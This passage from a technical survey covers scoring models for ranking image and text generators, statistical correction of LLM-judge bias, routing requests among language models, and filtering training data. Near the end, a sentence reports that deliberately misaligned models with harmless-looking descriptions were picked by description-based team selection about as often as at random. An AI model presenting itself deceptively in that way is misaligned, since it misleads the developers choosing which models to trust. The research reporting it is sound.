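*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used trained annotators instead of records of casual use. The annotators ranked four to nine images for each of 8,878 prompts, which gave 136,892 comparisons. The resulting scoring model gave the higher score to the image the annotators preferred in 65.1% of test pairs, about as often as two annotators agreed.

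Xu and colleagues also tested whether the average score could rank six generators. For each of 100 prompts from real users, they picked the best of ten images from each generator and ranked those images themselves. They then ranked the generators by number of wins, and compared this ranking with the mean score over all 1,000 images per generator and with the mean score on captions from MS-COCO, a collection of ordinary photographs.

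| Generator | Human wins | Mean score, user prompts | Mean score, photo captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openjourney | 507 | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 463 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| DALL·E 2 | 390 | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 362 | 0.13 | −0.09 |
| Versatile Diffusion | 340 | −0.25 | −0.55 |
| CogView 2 | 74 | −1.24 | −0.85 |

On user prompts the two rankings matched exactly, for a Spearman correlation of 1.00 (a measure of how well two orderings agree, where 0 means no relation). CLIP scores reached 0.60 on the same prompts, and FID reached 0.09 on the photo captions. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it covers only six generators, the researchers did the human ranking, and the top three mean scores are within 0.05 of one another.

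When the prompts were photo captions, DALL·E 2 rose from third to first, and the correlation with the human ranking fell to 0.77. The human ranking was based on user prompts, so part of the drop in correlation may reflect a real difference in what the generators do well. Because a mean score ranks generators for a particular mix of prompts, a developer needs prompts that resemble the intended use.

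*Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) enlarged the data to 798,090 choices over 433,760 images from nine generators and a collection of real photographs. The prompts came from photo captions and from users, and the team had ChatGPT rewrite the user prompts. About 15% of the original user prompts named the artist Greg Rutkowski and 28.5% mentioned the website ArtStation, which would favour generators trained on images with those labels. Giving every generator the same prompts removes the arbitrary constant, but the prompts can still favour some generators over others.

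The new scoring model reached 83.3% accuracy on the new test set, compared with 74.0% for ImageReward. On ImageReward's own test set, the two models scored 65.7% and 65.1%. The new test was easier partly because it included images from generators of very different quality. Two people agreed on 93% of comparisons between Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the much weaker GLIDE, but on only 65% of those between two versions of Stable Diffusion. High overall accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a scoring model can separate the leading generators.

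Wu and colleagues ranked generators by their average scores over 3,200 shared prompts, with 800 in each of four styles. The order depended on the style. For example, DeepFloyd-XL was seventh for animation but tied for second for photographs. The top two generators for animation scored 28.24 and 28.22, a gap that is probably too small to rank one above the other, since a single generator's average typically varied by about 0.14 between groups of 80 prompts.

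Researchers are still building scoring models for images, as Bai and colleagues did in 2026.

### Correcting automatic scores with a few human judgements

Scoring more prompts reduces random error but not the scoring model's bias, so a large evaluation can produce a precise but wrong average. Having people judge every output would remove that bias but would be very expensive. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) combines human and model scores. People judge a small random sample of outputs that the scoring model has also judged. The developer estimates the bias by averaging the model's score minus the human score across this sample, then subtracts that estimate from the model's average score on the large set.

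Let $f$ be the automatic judgement and $Y$ the human one. With $N$ prompts that only the scoring model has judged and $n$ that both have judged, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(f(X_j)-Y_j\bigr)$$

and its 95% confidence interval is

$$\hat\theta\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{f-Y}$ is the variance of the disagreement and $\sigma^2_f$ is the variance of the automatic judgements. Because $N$ is large, the first term mostly determines the width of the interval.

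Suppose a judge compares generators A and B on 5,000 prompts and picks A on 60% of them. On another 300 prompts from the same source, the judge picks A 183 times and people pick A 159 times. The judge picks A where people pick B on 42 of these prompts, and picks B where people pick A on 18. The judge therefore overstates A's win rate by 24/300, or 8 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 60 − 8 = 52%.

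The finite-sample formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) implies that, for verdicts with two outcomes, the variance of the disagreement is the disagreement rate minus the squared bias. Here that is 0.20 − 0.08², or 0.194. The variance of the judge's verdicts is 0.60 × 0.40, or 0.24. The margin is therefore 1.96 × √(0.194/300 + 0.24/5,000), or 5.2 percentage points.

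| Method | A's estimated win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 5,000 prompts | 60.0% | 58.6% to 61.4% |
| People alone, 300 prompts | 53.0% | 47.4% to 58.6% |
| Corrected estimate | 52.0% | 46.8% to 57.2% |
| Corrected estimate with a weight on the judge | 52.4% | 47.8% to 57.0% |

The judge's verdicts alone make A a clear winner. After correction, the evidence doesn't settle which generator people prefer.

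The last row uses a refinement from *PPI++* (2023). With the original method, poor automatic judgements can make the interval wider than the one from human labels alone. In a close contest, this happens when the judge and people disagree on more than about a quarter of prompts, which is common in matters of taste. The refinement multiplies the automatic judgements in both parts of the estimate by a weight between 0, which ignores the judge, and 1. It uses the weight that gives the narrowest interval. In the example, that weight is about 0.58.

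Arawjo gives a formula for how many human labels the weighted estimate is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1-\rho^2\left(1-n/N_{\text{total}}\right)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between human and automatic judgements, and $N_{\text{total}}$ is the total number of prompts. In the example, the correlation is 0.60 and there are 5,300 prompts, so the 300 human labels give an estimate about as precise as 456 human labels would alone. Arawjo recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4 and considers a judge with one below 0.2 not worth using.

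The same method can correct a reward model. The developer turns each pair of scores into a predicted winner and uses that prediction as $f$. Comparing the two scores also cancels the constant for that prompt.

### Corrected rankings of language models

Two groups tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a website where people write a prompt, see answers from two language models and vote for one. Chatzi and colleagues took 12 models and had GPT-4 judge the same pairs of answers as the voters. In each of 1,000 trials, they ranked the models from 6,336 comparisons. When they used only GPT-4's verdicts, the most likely position differed from the human ranking for 7 of the 12 models, including the top two. Adding human votes for 990 of the comparisons reduced the number of models that differed to 3.

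Their method gives each model a range of possible positions instead of a single rank. The ranges based on GPT-4's verdicts alone were narrower than the corrected ranges but wrong more often. Correcting the verdicts of GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus gave a better balance of precision and reliability than using the human votes alone, but correcting GPT-3.5's verdicts did not.

Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *AutoEval Done Right*, applied the correction to Bradley–Terry strengths for 20 models. Adding verdicts from GPT-4o mini made a small set of human votes as informative as a set 20% to 25% larger. When they estimated the accuracy of image classifiers, using each classifier's own confidence as the automatic judgement, the gain was about 50%. For ranking chatbots, then, the correction is more useful for removing bias than for reducing the number of human labels needed.

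The correction is needed even when the judge agrees closely with people. Arawjo simulated comparisons between systems that were equally good by human standards, and counted how often a statistical test on the raw judge scores found a difference. On five-point scales, these false alarms peaked when agreement was around 0.80 to 0.90, a level researchers usually call almost perfect. This is probably because an accurate judge adds little random noise, so even a small consistent bias looks significant.

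Bias can also hide a real difference. Arawjo used synthetic data to compare two versions of an interview coach on 60 practice sessions. The new version wrote shorter feedback, and the judge tended to score longer feedback higher. Although the judge's agreement with human scores was 0.83, it scored the new version 0.08 points lower out of 25, which amounted to a tie. After correction with human scores for 15 sessions, the new version was 1.43 points better, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The true gain built into the data was 1.5 points.

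### When the correction fails

The correction assumes that the labelled prompts are a random sample of the prompts being evaluated. If people label only short answers because those are quick to read, the sample measures the judge's bias on short answers and may miss a larger bias on long ones. Boyeau and colleagues warn that the intervals may then be invalid, and offer alternative estimates for when the mix of prompts has shifted.

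The judge must also be independent of the labels. A developer who reads where the judge and the labels disagree, adjusts the judge's instructions and then reuses the same labels will underestimate the judge's errors on other data. Arawjo advises tuning the judge on a separate set and counts even informal adjustments as a violation of this independence.

With very few labels, the estimate of the bias is unreliable. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels per generator and sets an absolute minimum of 15. Thirty labels are enough for the method to work, but in the example above they would leave a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, and separating two close generators takes hundreds of labels.

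Reusing one generator's labels to correct another's scores is riskier still, because a judge can make different errors on different generators, for instance by favouring one writing style. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied this with a related method. It estimates the share of right answers that the judge accepts, $q_1$, and the share of wrong answers that it rejects, $q_0$. If the judge accepts a share $p$ of all answers, the estimated accuracy is

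$$\hat\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

Suppose generator A is right 60% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones. Generator B is right 65% of the time, but the judge accepts only 80% of its right answers and 5% of its wrong ones. The judge then accepts 58% of A's answers and 53.75% of B's, so A scores higher even though B is more accurate. The formula recovers the true accuracies of 60% and 65% if it uses the judge's error rates on each generator separately. If it uses the judge's error rates on A for both, it estimates B's accuracy at 54.7% and still ranks A first.

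Fiedler found such a reversal in real data. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. Fiedler measured each judge by the formula's denominator, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect grading. On mathematics, the stronger judge scored 0.64 for Gemma's answers and 0.67 for Qwen's. On biology, it scored 0.18 for Gemma's and 0.53 for Qwen's. There, shared labels produced a confident estimate in the wrong direction. Weak judges make this worse, because dividing by a small number magnifies any mismatch.

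Ranking generators by mean score requires human labels for every generator, preferably on the same prompts. Comparing two generators directly requires only one set of labels, because each human vote compares an answer from each.

The correction also moves the result towards the labellers' preferences, including mistaken ones. Chatzi and colleagues point out that a voter may have a financial reason to favour one model, and their method assumes that votes are honest. If votes were dishonest, the method would treat an unbiased judge's disagreement with them as bias and correct the ranking in the wrong direction.

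## How can it pick the right model for each request?

The model with the best average can still be the wrong choice for many individual requests. *LLM-BLENDER* (Jiang, Ren and Lin, 2023) compared 11 open models' answers to the same 5,000 instructions. Vicuna gave the best answer most often, but for only 21% of the instructions. A product with access to several models can have all of them answer and use a scoring model to choose among the answers, which is best-of-N with more than one generator. Or it can predict from the prompt which model will do best and run only that one, which is called routing.

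### What each method costs

Suppose a product has six generators that each charge 1 cent per answer. Scoring an answer costs 0.1 cents, and running a small router costs 0.01 cents per prompt. Generating and scoring all six answers costs 6 × 1.1, or 6.6 cents per request, while routing the prompt to one generator costs 1.01 cents. At 100,000 requests a day, scoring all six answers costs $6,600 a day and routing costs $1,010.

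The router also needs training data. If all six generators answer 50,000 training prompts and a reward model scores the answers, the data costs $3,300 (300,000 answers at 1.1 cents each), which routing would save in less than a day.

Choosing after the models have answered can be more accurate than routing, because the scoring model sees the actual answers. Suppose generator A answers a certain prompt correctly 70% of the time and generator B 60% of the time, independently. A perfect router would send the prompt to A and succeed 70% of the time. If both answer, at least one is correct 88% of the time (1 − 0.3 × 0.4). Both are correct in 42% of cases and exactly one in 46%, so the scoring model has to pick the correct answer in more than about 61% of those split cases to beat the router.

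A cascade is a compromise between the two methods. A cheap model answers first, and the system calls a stronger model only if the scoring model rates that answer below a threshold.

### Choosing among answers from several models

Jiang and colleagues built an early system that chooses among answers after the models have written them. Its ranker, PairRanker, is a 400-million-parameter model that reads the prompt and two answers together and gives each answer a score. They trained it on pairs of answers to 100,000 instructions, labelling one answer in each pair as better if it scored higher on an automatic measure of similarity to a reference answer. With 11 models there are 55 pairs of answers, and PairRanker reads each pair in both orders. It then adds up the differences between each answer's scores and those of the answers it was paired with, and picks the answer with the highest total.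 A version that needs less computation goes through the answers once, keeping the better one after each comparison, and compares only 10 pairs.

ChatGPT then ranked the answers. PairRanker's choices had an average rank of 3.20, compared with 3.90 for the best single model and 6.14 for a random pick. Two rankers that scored each answer separately averaged 3.50 and 3.66. Adding a model that merged the top three answers into a new one improved the average rank to 3.01. These gains depend on ChatGPT's judgement, because Jiang and colleagues couldn't afford a large human evaluation.

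PairRanker takes one answer from each generator, but a system can also give more attempts to the generators that are doing well on a prompt. Geuter and Kornhardt (2025), in *ROBON*, do this with four generators and an ordinary reward model:

1. Each generator writes one response, and the reward model scores it.
2. The system tries adding each response to a selected set and keeps the one that gives the set the highest value.
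3. The generator that wrote it produces a new response, while the other three responses stay available.
4. When the budget runs out, the system returns the highest-scoring response in the set.

With the settings they used, the value of a set is practically

$$0.4\,r+0.6\,a$$

where $r$ is the score of the set's top response, between 0 and 1, and $a$ is the share of the set that gives the same final answer as that response. Suppose the top response scores 0.90 and three of the four responses in the set, including it, agree. The set's value is 0.36 + 0.45, or 0.81. Adding a fifth response that agrees raises the value to 0.84 even if its own score is mediocre. Adding one that scores 0.98 but gives an answer not yet in the set lowers it to 0.51, because the new top response has no support. The system therefore tends to leave out isolated answers that the reward model happens to love. When Geuter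 and Kornhardt removed the agreement term, accuracy fell significantly.

They also had to convert each score to a percentile among the same generator's past scores. With raw scores, the method did no better than the average single generator. But the conversion gives a weak generator's best work the same score as a strong generator's best work, so the method suits generators of similar ability.

| Total responses | Best-of-N with one generator (average of four) | Responses divided equally | RoBoN |
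|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 54.8% | 53.2% | 54.8% |
| 64 | 56.0% | 55.2% | 57.6% |
| 256 | 56.3% | 56.0% | 58.1% |

The table gives average accuracy on five sets of mostly mathematical and scientific questions. With one or four responses, the method, called RoBoN, did worse than a single generator. It gained nothing with 16 responses and 1.8 points with 256. Because it must receive each response before requesting the next, it can take up to N times as long as ordinary best-of-N. It also needs short answers that a program can match.

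The four generators include a mathematics specialist and two models built for code, yet their average baseline accuracies never differ by more than 0.3 points at these sizes. Accuracies would normally vary much more among such different models, so the gain needs independent replication.

### Learning to route from reward scores

A router can learn from the same reward scores without needing them for each new request. Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Routing to the Expert*, had six 13-billion-parameter models answer about 48,000 prompts and scored every answer with a reward model. For each prompt they turned the six scores into shares that add up to 1:

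$$p_i=\frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 would become 67%, 24% and 9%. Zooter, a router with 86 million parameters, then learned to predict these shares from the prompt alone. Its training targets combined each prompt's scores with the average scores for prompts on the same topic to reduce noise.

Their results compare routing directly with choosing afterwards, using the same six models on 26 tests:

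| Method | Models run per request | Average rank (lower is better) | Tests on which it came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat alone | 1 | 2.23 | 31% |
| WizardLM alone | 1 | 1.83 | 25% |
| Zooter | 1 | 1.94 | 44% |
| PairRanker, choosing afterwards | 6 | 3.39 | 17% |
| UltraRM, choosing afterwards | 6 | 1.53 | 72% |

The best reward model, UltraRM, beat the router, Zooter, but required about six times as much computation for generation. PairRanker did worse than either individual model in the table, even though it had beaten every individual model on its own benchmark. WizardLM had a slightly better average rank than Zooter, so the advantage of routing was less clear than Lu and colleagues suggested. They concluded that Zooter outperforms the best individual model, but they compared it with Llama-2-Chat.

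### Expected reward prediction

Hasanaliyev and colleagues simplified this approach in March 2026 by predicting each generator's average reward separately. They used 4,000 prompts, split equally among general chat, instruction following, mathematics and coding. Five generators, two Llama 3.1 models and three Gemma models, each wrote 32 responses to every prompt. A reward model scored all 640,000 responses, and the average of the 32 scores was the prediction target for that generator on that prompt.

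An existing language model first turns the prompt into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents the prompt's meaning. To make its prediction, the predictor multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. Each generator has its own set of weights, which Hasanaliyev and colleagues fitted on half of the prompts and tested on the other half.

The share of the variance that these predictions explained depended heavily on the reward model. The ranges below cover the five generators:

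| Reward model | All prompts | Coding | Mathematics | Instruction following | General chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 0.46 to 0.59 | 0.26 to 0.50 | 0.19 to 0.34 | 0.23 to 0.27 | 0.39 to 0.49 |
| GRM-2B | 0.29 to 0.45 | 0.51 to 0.61 | −0.21 to 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.19 | 0.24 to 0.30 |
| InternLM | 0.22 to 0.44 | 0.17 to 0.36 | 0.02 to 0.12 | −0.14 to 0.06 | 0.15 to 0.25 |

A value of 1 means perfect predictions, and a negative value means predictions worse than always guessing the category's average. Part of the success on all prompts comes from telling the categories apart. Within mathematics, the predictions were often nearly useless.

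Even a high explained variance doesn't guarantee good routing, because a router needs to predict the differences between generators. A prompt may be hard for every generator, or the reward model may add an arbitrary constant to all of its scores for that prompt. Predicting either effect raises the explained variance but doesn't help to choose between generators.

For each prompt $x$, the router picks the generator $i$ with the highest value of

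$$\hat r_i(x)-\lambda c_i$$

where $\hat r_i(x)$ is the predicted average reward, $c_i$ is the generator's cost, and $\lambda$ is how much reward the developer will give up to save one unit of cost. Hasanaliyev and colleagues took a generator's cost to be proportional to its number of parameters. Suppose the router predicts a reward of 1.8 for a 70-billion-parameter model and 1.2 for an 8-billion-parameter one. With $\lambda$ = 0.005 per billion parameters, the large model wins by 1.45 to 1.16. With $\lambda$ = 0.02, the small one wins by 1.04 to 0.40. The choice switches where $\lambda$ equals 0.6/62, or about 0.0097. A developer can therefore change the balance between quality and cost without retraining anything.

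The researchers measured regret, which is how far the chosen model's average reward falls short of the best model's on the same prompt. At every cost level, the router had lower regret than any single model. It also beat a version that used each model as often as the router did but shuffled which prompts went where, so the router's predictions carried information about individual prompts. It roughly matched or beat a rule that knew each prompt's category and always used the best model for that category.

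It performed about as well as Zooter, and Hasanaliyev and colleagues infer that Zooter probably worked by implicitly predicting rewards. Their version is easier to extend because a new generator needs only its own predictor. A router with one predictor for each pair of generators would need 10 for five generators and 190 for twenty, and in their tests pairwise predictors were no better at forecasting which of two generators would win.

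As with rankings of whole models, the generator with the highest average score may not be the one that wins most often. The router may pick a model that usually writes poor responses and occasionally a superb one, even though most users would prefer a more consistent one.

### Predicting success from a model's record

Adding a generator to that system requires 64,000 training responses, 32 for each of 2,000 prompts. V0, the value function that Zhang, Yao and colleagues designed for this choice, instead takes a generator's record as input when it makes a prediction, so it can assess a new generator without further training.

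The record lists 256 earlier prompts, each marked as solved or failed. An embedding model with fixed parameters converts each of these prompts and the new one into 1,024 numbers. A small trained component called an adapter reorganises these numbers into 1,008 features with consistent meanings, like the columns of a table. TabPFN, an existing model for making predictions from small tables, uses the 256 labelled rows to estimate the probability that the generator will solve the new prompt.

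During training, such a model can reduce its loss by learning each generator's average success rate and ignoring the prompt. Suppose that half of the training records come from a strong generator that solves 80% of its prompts, and half from a weak one that solves 20%. A model that always predicts 50% has an average cross-entropy loss (the usual penalty for inaccurate probabilities) of 0.69. Predicting 80% for the strong generator and 20% for the weak one, whatever the prompt, reduces the loss to 0.50. A router based on these predictions would send every request to the strong generator.

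Zhang and colleagues therefore combined two losses:

$$\mathcal L=0.25\,\mathcal L_{\text{rank}}+0.75\,\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}$$

The ranking loss, $\mathcal L_{\text{rank}}$, takes one prompt that a generator solved and one that the same generator failed, and applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the difference between their scores. The shortcut gives both prompts the same score, so it can't reduce this loss. The cross-entropy loss, $\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}$, keeps the predicted probabilities realistic, which matters when a router weighs them against cost.

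Combining the cross-entropy and ranking losses helped modestly. Given one prompt that a generator solved and one that it failed, a value function trained with both losses gave the solved one the higher probability 70.5% of the time, compared with 68.6% for cross-entropy alone and 57.8% for the ranking loss alone. The length of the record mattered more. With 32 past results, accuracy was 53.8%, barely better than guessing, and with 512 it was 73.3%.

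These figures are lower than V0's headline accuracy of 0.88 to 0.89 because, in the headline test, V0's training data could have included results from other versions of the generator on the same prompts. When Zhang and colleagues kept the test prompts out of training, V0's accuracy fell to between 0.69 and 0.71, while a conventional value function scored between 0.51 and 0.56. Since users mostly send prompts that weren't in a router's training data, the range of 0.69 to 0.71 is the better guide to how V0 would perform in a product.

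For routing, Zhang and colleagues put the cost into the record. Each past result receives the label

$$\beta r+(1-\beta)(1-c)$$

where $r$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $c$ is the cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is the importance of success. With $\beta$ = 0.7, a success at a cost of 0.1 gets a label of 0.97, a success at 0.9 gets 0.73, and a failure at 0.1 gets 0.27. The router picks the generator with the highest predicted label.

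The test of V0 used 11 open models and 12 benchmarks, mostly in mathematics. V0 balanced accuracy and cost better than two other learned routers, EmbedLLM and Model-SAT. However, these models were easy to route between. One mid-priced model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, was the most accurate on 11 of the 12 benchmarks and averaged 67.5%. A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 65.1% at half the cost, while the most expensive model averaged only 45.5%. A developer could have got most of the benefit by using only the first two.

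### How routers compare with simple baselines

Larger comparisons show that learned routers gain little. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) tested 10 routing methods with 33 models on 21 datasets and found that most performed about equally well. Several recent methods, including commercial ones, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists its average scores:

| Method | Average score |
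|---|---|
| Random model for each prompt | 48.79 |
| Best single model | 68.01 |
| Best router | 71.94 |
| Best model for each dataset, chosen with hindsight | 73.10 |
| A correct model for each prompt whenever there is one | 91.64 |

The best router closed about 17% of the gap between the best single model and a perfect choice of model for each request. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) tested 21 methods on five benchmarks and similarly found that accuracy levelled off well below what a perfect choice would achieve.

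Part of that gap is luck that no router could predict. If 33 models guessed independently on a question with four options, at least one would be right more than 99.9% of the time, and the question would then count as solvable in the last row of the table. Even with a perfect forecast of each model's chances, the router would have only a 25% chance of picking a model that answered correctly.

Commercial routers do no better with current models. Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, tested six of them in 14 settings, using 800 requests in eight categories that included coding, mathematics and office work. They compared each router with a random mix of Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 that cost the same on average. If a router's cost was 40% of the way from Flash's to Opus 5's, the mix sent a random 40% of requests to Opus 5. In all 14 settings, the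 router was less accurate than the random mix, by between 1.0 and 10.5 percentage points. Only the smallest gap was within the margin of error, and the researchers had fitted that router to their own training data.

The routers chose from long lists that included many inefficient models, which explains some of the gap. But none of them beat a random mix even when Wang and colleagues limited the mix to models the router offered.

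Wang and colleagues also criticise the usual rule of subtracting a multiple of cost from predicted quality. In a standard model of test results, a generator with ability $\theta$ solves a problem of difficulty $d$ with probability $\sigma(\theta-d)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Sending the problem to a generator with ability $\theta_1$ instead of a weaker one with ability $\theta_2$ therefore raises the chance of success by

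$$\sigma(\theta_1-d)-\sigma(\theta_2-d)$$

If the generators' abilities are 2 and 0, the gain is 46 percentage points for a problem of difficulty 1, but only 4 points for one of difficulty 5, because both generators will probably fail. The rule therefore sends moderately hard problems to the strong model and the hardest ones to the cheap model. In their data, using the strong model for the second-hardest fifth of requests gave 6.3 points more accuracy than using it for the hardest fifth.

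The rule also favours requests with short answers, since these cost less to send to an expensive model. Whether this is a fault depends on the developer's aim. The rule gives the most correct answers for the money, but a user with a very hard problem may value solving it far more than solving several easy ones.

Wang and colleagues built their own router, which sends difficult requests to the stronger of two models, and it didn't beat the random mix either. They argue that a router adds little to two or three well-chosen models, because current models differ more in overall strength than in what they are good at. A developer should therefore compare any router with a random mix of two efficient models before paying for it. Hasanaliyev and colleagues' router did beat a random assignment, but they tested it with older models and scored it with the same reward model they had used to train it.

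### Errors inherited from the scoring model

That last point applies to any router trained on scores. If the reward model overrates one generator's style, the router learns to send that generator too many prompts. The other generators never answer those prompts, so the product's records contain no evidence that they would have done better. Averaging over similar prompts, as Zooter does, reduces random errors but not consistent bias. Hasanaliyev and colleagues avoided this problem in one test by using 12,000 multiple-choice questions with known answers. Their router, which chose among four generators, beat Zooter and nearly matched the rule that was given each question's subject.

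*Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) describes routers trained on labels from a judge. For 79.3% of the test prompts from one dataset, the label was the smallest model in the pool. The routers learned to choose that model almost every time. Their accuracy was nearly the same whether they used all 13 input features, only those related to length, or only the rest. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, such a router got 54.1% of questions right, although at least one available model was right on about 82%. The judge's scores had understated this gap by 13 points.

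A router can also fail in the opposite direction, by choosing an expensive model when a cheaper one would have done. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey, describes work by Lai and Ye on routers that predict a score for each model. These routers chose the most expensive model too often as the budget increased. Many models have nearly equal predicted scores, so a small error can change the choice, and a larger budget lets the router pick a more expensive model for a tiny predicted advantage. According to the survey, a router also becomes outdated when a provider updates a model or when users start asking different things.

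### Which models to include

A router or ranker can only choose among the models a developer gives it, and the best individual models may not make the best combination. Suppose model A solves 80 of 100 problems, and model B solves 78, all of which A also solves. Model C solves only 50, but A fails 15 of them. If the system always chooses correctly, it solves 80 problems with A and B, and 95 with A and C. If it chooses at random, it solves an average of 79 with A and B, and only 65 with A and C. A weaker model that solves different problems is therefore worth adding only if the system is good at choosing when to use it.

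Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *You're Hired*, tested ways to pick four models from a pool of 32. The teams then worked together in several ways. In one, a language model read a description of each team member and sent the prompt to the most suitable one. In another, the team used the LLM-Blender method of ranking all the answers and merging the best. The table shows accuracy on arithmetic (GSM8K), truthfulness (TruthfulQA) and programming (MBPP):

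| Team | Routing: arithmetic | Routing: truthfulness | Routing: programming | Blending: arithmetic | Blending: truthfulness | Blending: programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 82.9 | 46.0 | 55.9 | 82.9 | 46.0 | 55.9 |
| Four highest individual scores | 78.9 | 46.5 | 58.1 | 85.5 | 42.3 | 55.9 |
| Four most different descriptions | 21.7 | 63.9 | 62.4 | 21.3 | 70.3 | 61.8 |
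| Two best, plus two that write most distinctively | 79.4 | 46.7 | 59.1 | 86.4 | 50.9 | 60.0 |

Choosing models with different descriptions gave the best results in the table on truthfulness and programming but did very badly on arithmetic, probably because it included models that could barely do it. Starting with the two strongest models and adding distinctive ones beat choosing the four top scorers in every column, although the routing differences are within the margin of error. With a second pool of ten variants of one model, this approach lost to choosing the top scorers in four of the six comparisons. Cao and colleagues conclude that no selection method is best for every kind of model collaboration.

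Enlarging the pool from 8 to 16 models helped some methods, but going from 16 to 32 helped little and sometimes made the team worse. A larger pool also makes it harder to exclude bad models. When Cao and colleagues added deliberately misaligned models with harmless-looking descriptions, selecting by description chose them about as often as random selection did. Having a language model interview each candidate excluded more of them than any other method.

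## Can it choose between training datasets?

The true value of a training dataset is how good a generator becomes by training on it. Developers usually want to know this before paying for the training, and scoring models offer a cheaper estimate. Developers use them in three ways. In filtering, they score the examples in an existing dataset and drop the low-scoring ones. In rejection sampling, a generator writes several answers to each prompt, and developers keep the best one, or all the correct ones, as training data. In dataset comparison, they rank whole candidate datasets, for instance by average score.

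An ordinary reward model's scores include an arbitrary constant that can differ from prompt to prompt. Such a model suits rejection sampling best, because the candidates all answer the same prompt and the constant doesn't affect their ranking. If a filter uses a single cut-off for all prompts, the constant can decide which examples it keeps. The constant can also distort comparisons of average scores between datasets unless they share the same prompts.

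### Why high-scoring examples may teach little

A score rates an answer, but an example's usefulness also depends on what the generator can already do and what else is in the dataset. A perfect answer to a question that the generator always gets right teaches it almost nothing. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) describes problems of useful difficulty as those that a given model solves sometimes but not always.

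Suppose a company has 1,000 support conversations, 700 about passwords and 300 about disputed bills, and can afford to train on 500. All the answers are equally good, but the scoring model prefers short, confident ones, so nearly all the top scorers are about passwords. Users ask about the two topics in the same 70:30 proportion. The accuracies in this invented example depend only on how many examples of each topic the generator saw:

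| Training set | Password examples | Billing examples | Accuracy on passwords | Accuracy on bills | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 500 by score | 490 | 10 | 90% | 40% | 75% |
| Random 500 | 350 | 150 | 88% | 75% | 84% |

The extra password examples add 2 points on passwords, but the missing billing examples lower performance on bills by 35 points. Taking the top-scoring half of the examples in each topic would avoid this loss.

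Real experiments show a similar effect. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, tested five scores that rate how hard an example is for a model, and found that choosing the hardest examples often did no better than choosing at random. They then sorted the examples into clusters and measured how much each subset's mix of clusters differed from the full dataset's. The larger the difference, the less accurate the model trained on that subset tended to be, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90.

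Pandia and colleagues also tried selecting for coverage alone. They grouped the data into as many clusters as the number of examples they needed, then took one example from each cluster. A model trained on 5% of a varied 50,000-example dataset, selected this way, scored 62.6% on MMLU, compared with 61.2% for a random 5% and 62.2% for the whole dataset. But on a programming test, the random 5% scored higher, with 36.5% compared with 31.8%.

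Keeping more hard examples doesn't always help either. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained only on the three easier levels of a mathematics dataset solved 29.0% of level-four problems, while one trained on all five levels solved 24.9%. A random subset the same size as the easy one did worse than the full dataset, so the smaller size doesn't explain the improvement.

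One simple compromise is to fill half the training set with the top-scoring examples and the other half with randomly chosen ones. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) found that this worked better than using only the top-scoring examples in three of five instruction-tuning experiments.

### Filtering out bad examples

The purpose of filtering is clearer when some examples are wrong. In *FALCON*, Lee, Rumsey and colleagues (2026) built a system that generates questions about a database, each paired with a query in the database language SQL. Some of the questions don't match their queries. To train a scoring model to catch these mismatches, they used more than 9,000 pairs and deliberately corrupted half of them. They tested the model on 181 human-labelled pairs, 16% of which were mismatched.

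The table compares it with three other filters. The last column follows from the published rates.

| Filter | Good pairs kept | Mismatched pairs removed | Mismatches among the pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained scoring model | 92.8% | 71.4% | 8 of 150 |
| Prompted 70-billion-parameter judge | 95.4% | 28.6% | 20 of 166 |
| Keep a pair if a larger model can reproduce the query | 9.8% | 92.9% | 2 of 17 |
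| Keep a pair if the generator can reproduce the query after training on the data | 3.9% | 100% | 0 of 6 |

Lee and colleagues report that their filter cut mismatches from 16% to 4%. The 4% appears to be a share of the original 181 pairs, since 8 of the 150 remaining pairs is about 5%. The two filters that required a model to reproduce the query removed almost everything, probably including most of the hard examples the system was meant to supply.

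Correctly matched pairs can still be the wrong training data. A model trained on 5,500 FALCON pairs exactly matched the reference query for only 0.8% of questions in Spider, a test written by people, while a model trained on Spider's own data matched 36%. FALCON's queries are mostly complex, and Spider's are mostly simple. Making Spider data 5% of the training set raised the result to 27%. Exact matching exaggerates the gap between the first two models because it counts correct queries as wrong if they are written differently from the reference. When scored on what their queries return, the FALCON-trained model got 0.32 and the Spider-trained model got 0.42.

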